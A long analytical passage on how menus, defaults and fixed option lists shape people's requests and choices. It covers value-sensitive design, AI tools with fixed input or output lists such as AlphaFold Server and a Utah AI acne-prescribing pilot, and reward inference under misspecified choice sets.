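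*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used more careful controls. It studied whether further training on apparently harmless material shifts a model's politics, and used human-written questionnaires as a check that needs no judge to interpret the answers. For the Political Compass Test, the researchers averaged results from two answer orders to cancel out a model's habit of picking the first option. They also used a German questionnaire that matches people with political parties and includes a neutral answer. A model scores two points for sharing a party's position, one if only one of them is neutral, and none if they disagree, with the points weighted by the probability that the model gives each answer. If a party supports a proposal and a model has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, a 20 per cent chance of being neutral and a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing, the model scores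 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.6.

Reversing the order of the options deals with order effects, much as Pew's random ordering did in 2008. But Pew's list still led 23 percentage points more voters to choose the economy than an open question did, and reversing the order cannot show what a model would have written without a list. The neutral option and the probabilities are more informative because they distinguish firm agreement from a slight preference for agreeing. Even so, they leave no room for an answer that questions a proposal's premise, and the score would count a model that would have given one as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

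### Experts and technical requests

Most of the people in these experiments were in a different situation from an engineer using a task template to instruct a machine. Pew's voters answered an unexpected phone call, and the participants in the gender study imagined a form they did not need. An engineer may have spent weeks on the problem and have measurements to enter.

*Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates factual questions, to which each person has a true answer, from questions of opinion. The width of a river is a factual question. An engineer who has measured 55 metres is unlikely to accept a default of 40, and if a menu offers only 40 and 60, it will force a wrong entry without changing the engineer's mind. But how much spare strength a bridge should have, and whether to save material, money or building time, are partly matters of judgement.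 Engineers may not have settled them before they see the options, so a list or a default can influence the request more.

Doctors are the closest comparison to engineers because they are trained professionals who enter a number into specialised software. In the Bronx, a default still changed about eight prescriptions in a hundred, so expertise alone does not protect people from defaults. But doctors write prescriptions quickly and often, and those in the same hospital may prescribe different quantities for the same condition. Engineers can discuss a request with colleagues and inspect the design before anyone builds it, which might weaken the effect. On the other hand, the doctors could see and replace the default, while a template's success criterion is fixed and may not even be visible as a choice.

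Researchers could test templates directly by giving engineers the same account of a site and a client's needs, then having half write their request to the machine freely and half fill in a template. Other engineers would check each request against the client's needs, reading them all in a common format that hid which method had produced them. The researchers could then tell whether a template made an engineer leave out a requirement or reminded the engineer to include it. Pew had no comparable standard for checking answers, since nobody knows which issue really decided a person's vote.

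## Value-sensitive design and other ways to correct a menu

Comparing templates with free requests could reveal that a template lacks something engineers need, but only once the template exists. *Value-sensitive design* is a method for finding such gaps earlier. Batya Friedman, who with Helen Nissenbaum traced bias in computer systems to three sources, has developed the method since the 1990s with colleagues at the University of Washington, including Peter Kahn and Alan Borning.

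Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, count anything that people consider important in life as a value, including friendship, clean air and morning tea. They divide the designers' work into three investigations:

- *Conceptual.* Designers work out whom a system will affect, what those people stand to gain or lose, and which values are involved. They also define each value precisely enough to check whether a design supports it.
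- *Empirical.* Designers use interviews, surveys, experiments and observation to learn how people understand those values, and whether people act as they say they do.
- *Technical.* Designers examine how existing software helps or hinders the values, or build something that supports them better.

Designers should repeat these investigations, because a survey may turn up a value they overlooked and a prototype may show that they defined one badly.

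The method considers *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected by a system without using it, as well as *direct stakeholders*, who use the system or its output. Designers of medical records systems, for example, have often considered insurers, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. In one of the Washington projects, a large screen in an office showed a live view of a public plaza. The researchers realised that the people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be shown, so they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy.

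Friedman and colleagues think that a design makes some values easier to support than others, but that designers cannot settle its effects in advance because these depend on what people use it for. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold its staff to account but makes privacy difficult. Klenk similarly ties an object's values to the actions it makes more likely.

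### Asking permission for cookies

An early project concerned *cookies*, small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59 per cent of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

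Friedman, Edward Felten and their colleagues began by defining informed consent, using criteria from the ethics of research on human subjects, where the problem was much older. A person must receive accurate information about the likely harms and benefits (disclosure) and understand it (comprehension). They must also be free from coercion (voluntariness), be capable of deciding (competence), and have a clear chance to accept or refuse, and to withdraw later (agreement).

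They then used these criteria to examine how the two main browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had changed between 1995 and 1999. Cookies had become more visible, and users had more ways to refuse them. But by default, both browsers still accepted every cookie without telling the user. Users who asked for information about a cookie could not find out how it might harm or benefit them. Internet Explorer also made users refuse cookies one at a time if they were third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site the user is visiting.

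The team rebuilt part of Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened information about that cookie and controls for managing it.

Early versions supported consent at the expense of usability. User tests led the team to add a sixth criterion, *minimal distraction*. Too many requests for consent can defeat their purpose, because people who constantly have to answer trivial questions may stop paying attention before a serious one arrives, or may accept or refuse everything by rote. A sidebar meets this criterion better than a series of pop-up questions, since users can ignore it until something catches their eye.

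The project is good evidence that designers can find an assumption in a default and design an alternative. It is much weaker evidence that the alternative changed what people chose, because Friedman and colleagues give no figures comparing the cookies people accepted in the old and new browsers. Websites still decided which cookies to offer and what each one did.

### A menu of consequences for city planners

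UrbanSim is a computer simulation of how a city region might develop over twenty years or more under different plans, such as a new railway or motorway. It presents its results as *indicators*, for example the ratio of car trips to bus trips or the area of countryside lost to building each year. Users select indicators from a list, so the list limits which consequences of a plan they can compare. Somebody who wants a neighbourhood where people can walk to the shops needs an indicator that measures walking.

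Borning's team decided that the software should support fairness, accountability and democracy for everybody. It should neither favour nor rule out the values that its users would disagree about, which included affordable housing, property rights, open space and room for businesses to expand.

That decision affected the model as well as the list. Simulating pedestrians requires a finer map than simulating cars, so a team that settled for the coarser map would have built software that people could use to study drivers' concerns but not pedestrians'. Friedman and Nissenbaum's term for this is technical bias. The team also stored the results in a database that programmers could query in new ways, so they could add an indicator without rebuilding the simulation.

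The list still needed explaining, and any explanation of why an indicator matters is likely to favour one side. Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) described the problem as balancing fairness with presenting diverse advocacy positions. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) describes their solution, which was to put description and advocacy on separate web pages. The technical pages defined each indicator, explained how to interpret it and displayed the code that computed it. On other pages, outside organisations said which indicators they thought mattered and why. The model was Washington State's voters' pamphlet, in which the attorney general describes a proposal and each side then argues its case. The researchers did not think the descriptive part could be entirely neutral, and noted that people often sue over the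 pamphlet's official titles.

Three organisations took part. Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group, focused on urban sprawl and chose two indicators, population density and the share of people living in compact neighbourhoods. The Washington Association of Realtors, which represents estate agents, organised its page around a strong economy, housing opportunities, good schools and parks, safe neighbourhoods and transport choices. King County, which includes Seattle, tracked five policy areas, but UrbanSim had indicators for only one, land use. The county could not yet use the list to compare plans by their effect on affordable housing, which was one of its official categories.

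The organisations could recommend new indicators, which gave them more influence than most users of a menu have, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have an equal share in the design. The researchers had also chosen the organisations, preferring those that had already published their views, and wrote the first draft of each page at the organisation's request. UrbanSim provided the participation that Winograd had conceded was necessary, but only for three organisations, so residents whom none of them represented had no page.

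### How often designers complete the method

Most published work on value-sensitive design does not produce a finished system. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, reviewed papers from 1996 to 2016 and found 113 that applied or developed at least part of the method. Only 17 of these developed a technology using all three investigations, while 63 only defined values. The other 33 proposed new techniques or extensions. Excluding those 33, about a fifth of the papers completed the method. Only four of the 17 complete projects, including the one on cookies, reported returning to an earlier investigation.

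Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, found that 21 of 37 studies in work on AI included all three investigations, a much higher completion rate. Only one reported repeating any of them, though researchers may repeat an investigation without mentioning it in a short paper. The higher completion rate need not mean that practice has improved, because Cociancig and Heuer excluded papers that did not apply the method to a technology, which may have removed many purely theoretical ones.

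Dividing the method into three parts may itself discourage designers from repeating them. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* warns that the division can lead designers to think they can identify the key values before they know the place and the people. For example, someone designing a booking form might choose "accuracy" as the value behind the surname field, define it as a match with the passport, and only then discover that some passports have no surname.

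Neither review measured whether the complete projects produced better software than the incomplete ones. A designer therefore has reasons to expect all three investigations to be worth doing, but no estimate of how much they help.

### Objections to the method

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design gives designers no clear procedure for finding stakeholders. Winkler and Spiekermann's findings support this objection, since only three of the 17 complete projects they examined described a specific or repeatable method. One team brainstormed, another combined reading with interviews, and the third sorted people by how they would interact with the technology.

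In their early work, Friedman and her co-authors advised designers to give priority to people whom a system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, also ask designers to give reasons for leaving a group out as well as for including one. This makes it harder to ignore people quietly, but it does not help with people whom nobody has thought of. The programmers who treated every "Miss" as a child could not have given a reason for leaving out adult British women who use that title, because they did not know such women existed.

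Manders-Huits's other objection is that what people value doesn't establish what they ought to value. Suppose a flat-sharing website surveys its users and finds that most of them want to filter applicants by nationality. The survey reliably shows what users want, but not whether the site ought to add the filter. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* counts this among the method's three main problems, along with its failure to justify trade-offs between values and researchers' tendency to hide their own influence. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* also finds the method poorly equipped to distinguish defensible ethical values from users' preferences.

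Friedman and colleagues, who founded value-sensitive design, state that facts about the world do not by themselves establish what is right, and their projects did not simply follow public opinion. A poll showed that 88 per cent of users wanted websites to ask for consent, but the criteria for consent came from research ethics. Similarly, Borning's team committed UrbanSim to fairness without asking whether most residents wanted it.

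This reply works for those two projects, but it raises the question of where designers should get their principles. Friedman and David Hendry declined to adopt a single ethical theory because moral debate is "rife with disagreement", and they regard the resulting flexibility as a strength. Some researchers have chosen a theory themselves, for instance by basing the design of healthcare robots on the ethics of care. According to Cociancig and Heuer, adopting a theory in the AI studies they reviewed in practice only replaced one finite list of values with another and established which values should take priority. That may be more useful than it sounds, since a stated order of priority at least gives other people something specific to dispute.

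Agreement on a value also leaves the design open. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* cites Ibo van de Poel's observation that the step from values to technical requirements "is hardly deductive", because the same value permits more than one specification. A designer who values consent to cookies could build a sidebar, a pop-up question or a browser that refuses all cookies until the user permits them. In 11 of the 17 complete projects, the designers looked through existing technology for features that matched their values, relying mainly on what they already knew. Their habits can therefore shape the interface again after they have consulted everyone else.

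### The list of values

Value-sensitive design has its own list of values that technology often affects. Friedman and Kahn named twelve, such as privacy, trust, autonomy and environmental sustainability, and later added courtesy. Friedman and colleagues call the list incomplete, doubt that any list could be complete, and mention humour, loyalty and musicality among its omissions. They also say that it draws mostly on two traditions in moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and the other with consequences.

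Borning himself joined the critics in 2012, when he and Michael Muller argued that researchers should fit lists of values to particular settings and make their own values known. They also wanted the method's advocates to moderate their claim that some values are universal. Friedman and Hendry later did so, saying that the method gives no definitive answer on this question. Friedman, Hendry and Borning ask designers to be open about their own values and about those a project explicitly supports.

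A list of suggested values may steer designers as Pew's list of issues steered voters, even though both allow other answers. Of the thirteen listed values, Cociancig and Heuer found autonomy in 17 of the 37 AI studies and privacy in 15, but none of the studies addressed universal usability, the aim of enabling everyone to use a technology successfully. In the studies, most of the values came more often from the literature or the researchers' own outlook than from the people the system would affect. The studies also addressed values outside the list, including transparency, justice and reliability. There was no comparison group of designers who worked without the list, so the extent of its influence is unknown.

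### Three repairs to the travel form

A designer with no time for three investigations can still change particular features of a menu. The employer's travel form preselects "plane" and has no entry for a video call or an accessible taxi, and no single repair fixes all of these faults.

| Repair | What an employee could do | What someone else would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Add a free-text box | Ask for a video call or an accessible taxi | How to classify the request, and whether to grant it |
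| Remove the preselected option | No longer request a flight by leaving the form untouched | Which modes of travel the list contains |
| Let users reshape the form | Rearrange the list or ask for a new entry | Which requests the booking system will accept |

Of the three, free text lets people ask for the widest range of things, and both Horsman and Winograd recommended it. But if the booking software accepts only five modes of travel, a clerk will have to read the employee's note and either arrange the taxi by hand or record it as one of the five.

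Putting the box beside the list would probably achieve less than replacing the list with the box, since few of the voters who heard Pew's list named anything outside it. Any requests that do arrive are still useful, because if several people asked for accessible taxis, the travel office would know to add that option.

Removing a preselected option is easier and may have a large effect, as it seems to have had on prescriptions at the Memphis hospital. However, people who want to get past a form can fill an empty field with the first answer as carelessly as they would have accepted the default.

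*Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn, 2024) describes the design of a consent form for patients deciding whether to donate their medical data to research. Such forms tend to be long and hard to understand, and some people ignore them. The researchers held workshops to find out what patients valued, then designed a prompt that encourages people to reflect on their values when they decide. In an online experiment, the new design increased *value congruence*, the match between people's choices and their attitudes towards the possible outcomes. The researchers then adapted the form with experts, and patients at a German university hospital evaluated it.

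Value congruence is a better measure of a consent form than the number of people who agree, because it does not assume that sharing data is right or wrong. But people's choices can match their values only if the form offers options that fit them. Someone who would share data with universities but not with drug companies needs a form that separates the two. Prompting them to reflect will not help them make that choice if the form doesn't offer it.

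Leimstädtner also worked on an earlier study that made users wait before continuing, which helped counteract the influence of a default. Delays and prompts conflict with the minimal distraction that Friedman's team wanted for cookies. They make more sense for a decision that a patient makes once, about sensitive records, than for one that a browser user faces on every website.

### Interfaces that users can change

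AI tools can now generate and alter interfaces on request, so in principle users need not accept the first version. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, investigated why users often accept it anyway. They showed ten people interfaces that Claude Artifacts, a commercial tool, had produced for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. The participants said what they would keep or change in each, what they would prefer, and whether they would really make the change.

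They made 332 requests. The largest group, 123, concerned how a component behaved, for example whether users could enter their own figures and see the result. Another 175 fell into smaller groups, about how components represented information, how much they showed, what form they took or what they emphasised. The remaining 34 were about whether a component should be there.

People often wanted different things from the same component. The event planner showed the budget as a pie chart. One participant wanted to open each slice to see a more detailed chart, while another wanted a plain list because "what to buy matters, not percentages". A third didn't need the proportions at all. A designer who consulted only one of them would have built something that didn't suit the other two.

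The participants also explained why they would not have made such requests unprompted. One said that shadows and rounded edges looked like a finished product, and that plain boxes would have made him think he could change something. Another could not imagine anything better after seeing the completed version. Some knew what they wanted but feared that the tool would misunderstand and change parts they liked. One had once asked for an addition, received a completely rebuilt interface, and concluded that editing was impossible. A text box would not remove these obstacles, because the participants could already type whatever they liked to such a tool.

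The count of 332 comes from ten people whom researchers asked about one interface after another. Being asked may have prompted some requests that they did not much care about, and the count does not measure how many changes they would have wanted in ordinary use. The explanation about finished-looking interfaces rests on what participants said about themselves. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to a polished or a plain version of the same interface and counting the changes they request without prompting.

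Kim and colleagues propose interfaces that invite users to change them. In their example, a researcher wants to collect co-authors' comments from several documents and messages. The system asks which comments to include, then shows a rough sketch with several possible layouts, and the researcher replaces a long list with a board of columns. The finished page keeps small marks the researcher can click to see alternatives or request a change. Twelve people who tried such interfaces found them useful. Their responses to the invitations varied more between people than between tasks, which suggests that no single way of asking will suit everyone. Three other people used the system for three days and developed clearer preferences about how it should ask them.

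Users who choose among the suggested layouts are still choosing from a list, even though the system made that list for one person and one task. Kim and colleagues also chose the six ways the invitations can vary, such as how rough the sketch looks and how insistently the system prompts them. The rough sketch leaves users the most freedom because it can lead them to imagine a layout the system did not suggest. But most of the 332 requests were about how an interface displays or handles information, which a tool can change without anyone else's permission. An employee who redrew the travel form to include an accessible taxi would still need the travel office to agree to pay for one.

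## AI tools that work from fixed lists

Many AI tools have lists that only their owners can extend. An *input list* limits what users can put in a request, while an *output list* limits what the AI can return, whatever the user asked for. AlphaFold Server, a website that predicts the shapes of molecules, has an input list. An AI that prescribes acne treatments in Utah has an output list. Persona-L, a research tool that simulates people with Down syndrome, has an input list whose entries describe people.

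### The molecules on AlphaFold Server

AlphaFold Server is the public website for AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. The Singapore Consensus gave AlphaFold as its example of a narrow AI, so the server's menu is a good place to look for human choices in a purely technical subject.

AlphaFold Server predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and other molecules fit together. Users can enter any sequence of building blocks for a protein or a strand of DNA or RNA, within limits on size, but they have to pick most other things from a list. According to *AlphaFold Server*, a guide to the tool from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), the tool supports only the listed *ligands* (small molecules that attach to larger ones), ions and chemical modifications. To modify a protein, for instance, a user clicks on one of its building blocks and chooses from the options that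 appear.

AlphaFold 3 itself accepts far more molecules than the Server does. According to Mintlify's *Specifying Ligands and Modifications*, a hosted copy of the model's documentation, someone who runs the code directly can name any molecule in a standard chemical dictionary, write out a molecule's structure as a line of text, or supply a full description of their own. A chemist could therefore describe a newly invented molecule to AlphaFold 3 but not to the Server. The Server's menu offers less than the model behind it can handle, unlike Facebook's gender menu, which offered more than the schema behind it could represent.

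*FoldScript 1.2*, a French program from IBCP for drawing protein structures, has a table that supposedly covers every ligand AlphaFold 3 offers. This presumably means the ligands on the AlphaFold Server, since the model itself accepts any molecule. Excluding nine codes for the building blocks of DNA and RNA, the table has 45 entries, including ten ions (such as calcium and zinc), seven sugars, several forms of chlorophyll, and ATP, which supplies cells with energy. If the table is complete and up to date, the Server offers at most 45 ligands and ions, plus its chemical modifications.

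EMBL-EBI calls the listed ligands "biologically common". The list suits a biologist studying how a cell's own parts fit together, but not a chemist looking for a new drug, since most candidate drugs do not occur in cells. In Akrich's terms, the list contains a script for the biologist.

The published reasons only partly explain the Server's limits. EMBL-EBI attributes "a few limitations" to the licence terms but does not link any missing molecule to a particular term. The Server limits each job to 5,000 *tokens*, where one token is a building block of a protein, DNA or RNA, or one atom of a ligand. EMBL-EBI says this limit exists because large structures need a lot of computing power. Some omissions exist because the software lacks an ability, such as predicting the positions of water molecules. A user who does not find a molecule on the list cannot tell whether the software cannot handle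 it or the owners chose not to offer it.

Other restrictions are commercial. The terms permit only non-commercial use, so a drug company would gain nothing from a longer list. The terms also forbid using the Server's predictions in screening tools or in docking software, which tests how a small molecule fits into a protein. Without this ban, a university chemist could easily get around the list by getting a protein's shape from the Server and fitting an unlisted drug into it with another program.

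That chemist can also install the model's code. But the code is no use without the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and according to EMBL-EBI only researchers at non-commercial organisations can request them. Users also need suitable hardware. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* promises predictions for anyone, "regardless of access to resources". Researchers without powerful computers benefit most from that promise, but they are also the least able to avoid the list.

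The Server does not account for membranes, the fatty layers around cells, where many proteins sit. Some users work around this with a molecule from the list. EMBL-EBI mentions reports that adding 50 to 100 molecules of a fatty acid, such as oleic acid, imitates a membrane and may even lead the software to the correct shape. Oleic acid has 20 atoms apart from hydrogen, so a hundred molecules take up about 2,000 of the 5,000 tokens. Like the passengers who type "Mr" as a first name, these users enter something the form accepts to express something it has no option for.

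### The treatments an AI can prescribe in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI that issues patients' first prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes how patients enter their medical details and upload photographs of their faces, which the AI analyses before recommending a treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI has to choose from a short list of topical treatments. Patients do not see a menu of drugs.

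The company proposed the plan, but the state had to agree to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out the usual steps. Officials review a company's proposal, consult outside experts and may ask for revisions. They then test the product and negotiate terms. The office cannot grant an exemption alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the state's licensing division is also a party to the agreement with Nolla.

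The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) restricts the exemption to the services in Nolla's proposal. If the company wanted its AI to prescribe antibiotic tablets, every party would have to approve the change in writing, which would leave a better record of who approved it than most menus have. The agreement also specifies that the state is not endorsing the technology.

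Nolla says it started with acne for safety reasons, describing acne treatment as "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The agreement also guards against commercial influence by barring Nolla from advertising a specific product to Utah users of its AI unless it labels the advertisement and discloses any deal to promote or recommend that product. This is a sensible precaution, since a place on a short list of treatments would be worth money to a manufacturer.

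Doctors check fewer prescriptions as the pilot proceeds. ABC News gives the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
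3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a clinician.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. By the third stage, most patients will receive a prescription that no doctor has seen, so their safety will depend much more on the list.

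The agreement rate may overstate how good the AI's prescriptions are. The physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written, which works much like a default, and in the Bronx a default changed what doctors prescribed. The rate also depends on which question the physicians answer. If a patient would do best on tablets that aren't on the AI's list, a physician might still accept a cream as a reasonable treatment. The physician would disagree with the AI only if asked what to prescribe from the whole pharmacy, and that disagreement would show that the list had left out the best treatment.

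The company's clinicians handle requests for medicines that are not topical, and *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. Patients can also message a physician at any time without paying extra. Referral is therefore the residual category of this output list. It is more useful than the "Other" on a disease report because it sends the patient to someone who can find out what is wrong.

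An AI with a shorter list of outputs can have more discretion than one with a longer list. Under an earlier Utah agreement, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a doctor has already chosen the patient's medicine. Nolla's AI has fewer treatments available but makes the first choice itself. In a third pilot, Legion uses AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to agree with physicians in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Those targets are higher than Nolla's 95 per cent but not necessarily stricter, because whether to renew a prescription is close to a yes-or-no question. Even two doctors would probably agree on that more often than on which cream to try.

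### The ages and jobs in Persona-L

Designers often invent a *persona*, a fictional user with particular goals and habits, to keep real users in mind. Persona-L creates personas of people with Down syndrome. The designer sets the persona's age, gender and occupation, picks a theme such as employment or family, and selects abilities, obstacles and kinds of support. The designer can then chat with the persona, whose replies come from a language model that draws on published accounts of real experiences.

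In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with ten family caregivers and professionals, such as speech therapists, who each had at least a year's experience of supporting people with Down syndrome. In sessions of 60 to 80 minutes, the participants created three personas, questioned one in depth, rated it and discussed it with the researchers. They also looked for stereotypes in its replies, first unaided and then with software that flagged suspect sentences.

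The highest age in the menu was 40, because the researchers' data covered people aged 10 to 40. Several participants thought the limit reflected an outdated belief that people with Down syndrome die young. One pointed out that they "can live into their forties, sometimes even fifties". The menu showed the limit without the reason for it. A note beside the field might have prevented the misunderstanding, but a designer working on a product for 50-year-olds would still have had no suitable persona.

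The occupations were harder to fix because the participants wanted different things. One thought only "very high functioning" people could do jobs such as waiter or customer service professional. Another said many of the young people she knew went into day programmes after leaving school and that most would never have a job. But Wu and colleagues also report complaints that the list was too restrictive. Removing "Waiter" would satisfy the first participant, but the list would imply that people with Down syndrome do not wait tables. The list of abilities caused similar trouble because it included teamwork, which one participant had never found to be a strength in the children she worked with.

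The software for flagging stereotypes classified about 82 per cent of its test sentences correctly, but it could not have caught any of this because it examines only the sentences the language model writes. The participants noticed the age limit because they had to use the form.

Stereotypes also appeared in the chat, where the model wrote without choosing from a menu. Participants found the persona too articulate and relentlessly cheerful. "Everything has an exclamation point", one complained. Replacing the menus with text boxes would not have solved that. Everyone used the same menus with the same model, so the study cannot show how much the menus contributed to the personas' faults.

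The sample's makeup is a more serious problem than its size, because all the participants were caregivers or professionals and none took part as a person with Down syndrome. In value-sensitive design, people with Down syndrome would be indirect stakeholders, because designers use Persona-L to make products for them. Caregivers know a great deal about them, but a caregiver's doubts about who can work as a waiter may be another assumption that the list should not include. Wu and colleagues propose that people with Down syndrome and their caregivers contribute their own experiences to future versions.

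### Who can tell that something is missing

A biologist who wants an unlisted molecule notices immediately that it is missing. A patient in Utah never sees the treatments the AI could not choose, so a doctor has to look for omissions on the patient's behalf. Omissions from Persona-L are the easiest for its intended users to miss, because a designer who relies on a simulated person may not know anyone like that person. This is a good reason to have people who know the subject review a list of human characteristics before anyone uses it.

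Output lists provide protection that input lists do not. If a patient gives false information or the AI misreads a photograph, the AI still cannot prescribe a dangerous tablet. (Some safety researchers would limit a question-answering AI to listed answers for a similar reason.) The protection is incomplete, since a patient whose rash is not acne could get a useless cream and delay seeing a doctor. AlphaFold Server's list, by contrast, restricts the molecules in a request but not the structures the AI can produce.

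Three tools are too few to establish how common such lists are, or how often they change what people ask for. AlphaFold is famous, Nolla needed the state's permission, and Wu and colleagues set out to find stereotypes, so all three are better documented than most AI tools and may be unusual in other ways. None of the evidence compares people who used a list with similar people who did not. The tools also differ in subject, users and regulation, so it is impossible to attribute any difference between them to the type of list. For example, Utah scrutinised Nolla's plan because the AI prescribes medicine, and would presumably have done so even if patients had picked the cream themselves.

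Limiting an AI's outputs to a fixed list also doesn't limit the information it receives about people. Nolla's AI can choose from only a few treatments, but it receives photographs of patients' faces and details of their families' health, and patients check in every week to report their progress. By contrast, AlphaFold Server can produce an enormous variety of structures from requests that describe only molecules.

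## What can be inferred from a choice on a menu

How much a request can reveal about the person who made it depends partly on how many different requests the menu allows. Suppose an engineering firm's menu has 16 task templates, each with three blanks of eight options. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so the choice of template carries at most 4 bits and the choice for each blank at most 3. A complete request therefore carries at most 13 bits, enough to distinguish 8,192 requests, and everything else in the task comes from whoever wrote the templates.

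Requests carry the full 13 bits only if users make all 8,192 possible requests equally often. If half the requests use one template and the rest are spread evenly over the other fifteen, the choice of template carries about 3 bits instead of 4. The 13-bit limit is per request, so a hundred requests from the same engineer can carry up to 1,300 bits. A single blank that accepts any whole number from 0 to 999 can carry nearly 10 bits, more than all three eight-option menus together.

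Two engineers with different needs may send the same request because neither found anything closer on the list, so counting the bits in a choice does not show what the choice means.

### Menu dependence

Economists have traditionally treated choices as evidence of preferences. If someone takes the train when the coach was also available, economists infer that the person prefers the train, and they usually assume that the other options don't affect that preference. An example that goes back to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957 casts doubt on that assumption. A diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The two choices look inconsistent, but the frog's legs may be a sign that the restaurant has a skilled chef, which is a good reason to risk the steak.

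The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A choice shows *menu dependence* when its meaning depends on what else was on offer.

The meaning of a free-form message in The Coordinator also depended on the menu, because readers knew that the sender could have chosen "Request". On the employer's travel form, a disabled employee's choice of "own car" would be fairly good evidence that they like to drive if the list included an accessible taxi, but poor evidence if it did not. If a database stores the choice without the list, someone reading it later can't tell which was the case.

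### The standard model of reward inference

AI researchers use the term *reward inference* for working out what people want from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many kinds of behaviour, from demonstrating a task to switching off a robot. In each case, the person picks from a *choice set*, the options they could actually have picked. The probability that they pick option *c* is:

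P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c*′))

- *C* is the choice set, and the sum Σ covers every option *c*′ in it, including *c*.
- *r*(*c*) is the *reward* of option *c*, a number for how much the person values it.
- β measures how reliably the person picks what they value most. At 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best option.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

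A system can use the formula in reverse. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the person's values, multiplies each one by the probability that someone with those values would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a journey planner has to judge whether a user is thrifty or needs a route without steps. The two kinds of user value three routes as follows:

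| User | A (fast) | B (cheap) | C (step-free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Needs step-free access | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The planner initially assigns equal probability to both kinds, and β is 1. A lift on route C is out of order, so the real menu contains only A and B. The user picks B.

1. A thrifty user would pick B with probability e² / (e⁰ + e²) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88.
2. A user who needs step-free access would pick it with probability e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73.
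3. The probability that the user is thrifty is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.73), or about 55 per cent.

The planner gains very little information from the choice of B, because both kinds of user would probably have picked it. A choice between two routes can carry up to 1 bit, but a choice from this menu provides on average only about 0.03 bits about which kind of user made it.

Suppose the planner wrongly assumes that C was on offer. Its estimate of the probability that a thrifty user would make the observed choice falls to 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67, because some thrifty users would have taken C. The estimate for the other user falls much further, to 2.72 / 23.80, or 0.11, because that user would usually have taken C. The planner therefore puts the probability that the user is thrifty at about 85 per cent.

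This error can change which route the planner recommends once the lift is working again. At 55 per cent, the planner recommends route C, which has the higher expected value (1.9 against 1.5 for B). At 85 per cent, it recommends B (1.9 against 1.3 for C), and a user who needs step-free access gets a route worth 1 instead of 3.

Watching the same user for longer would not correct the mistake. If the user had picked A, a planner with the correct menu would have put the probability of thrift at 31 per cent, and the mistaken planner at 68 per cent. Either pick lowers the mistaken planner's estimate of the probability that the user needs step-free access, because it treats both as a refusal of C.

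### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Jeon and colleagues warned that a system may get the choice set wrong when nobody has written it down. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied the effects of this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Software that studied Ryanair's sales might similarly have concluded that customers wanted travel insurance, when some had not looked for "refuse insurance" in a list of countries.

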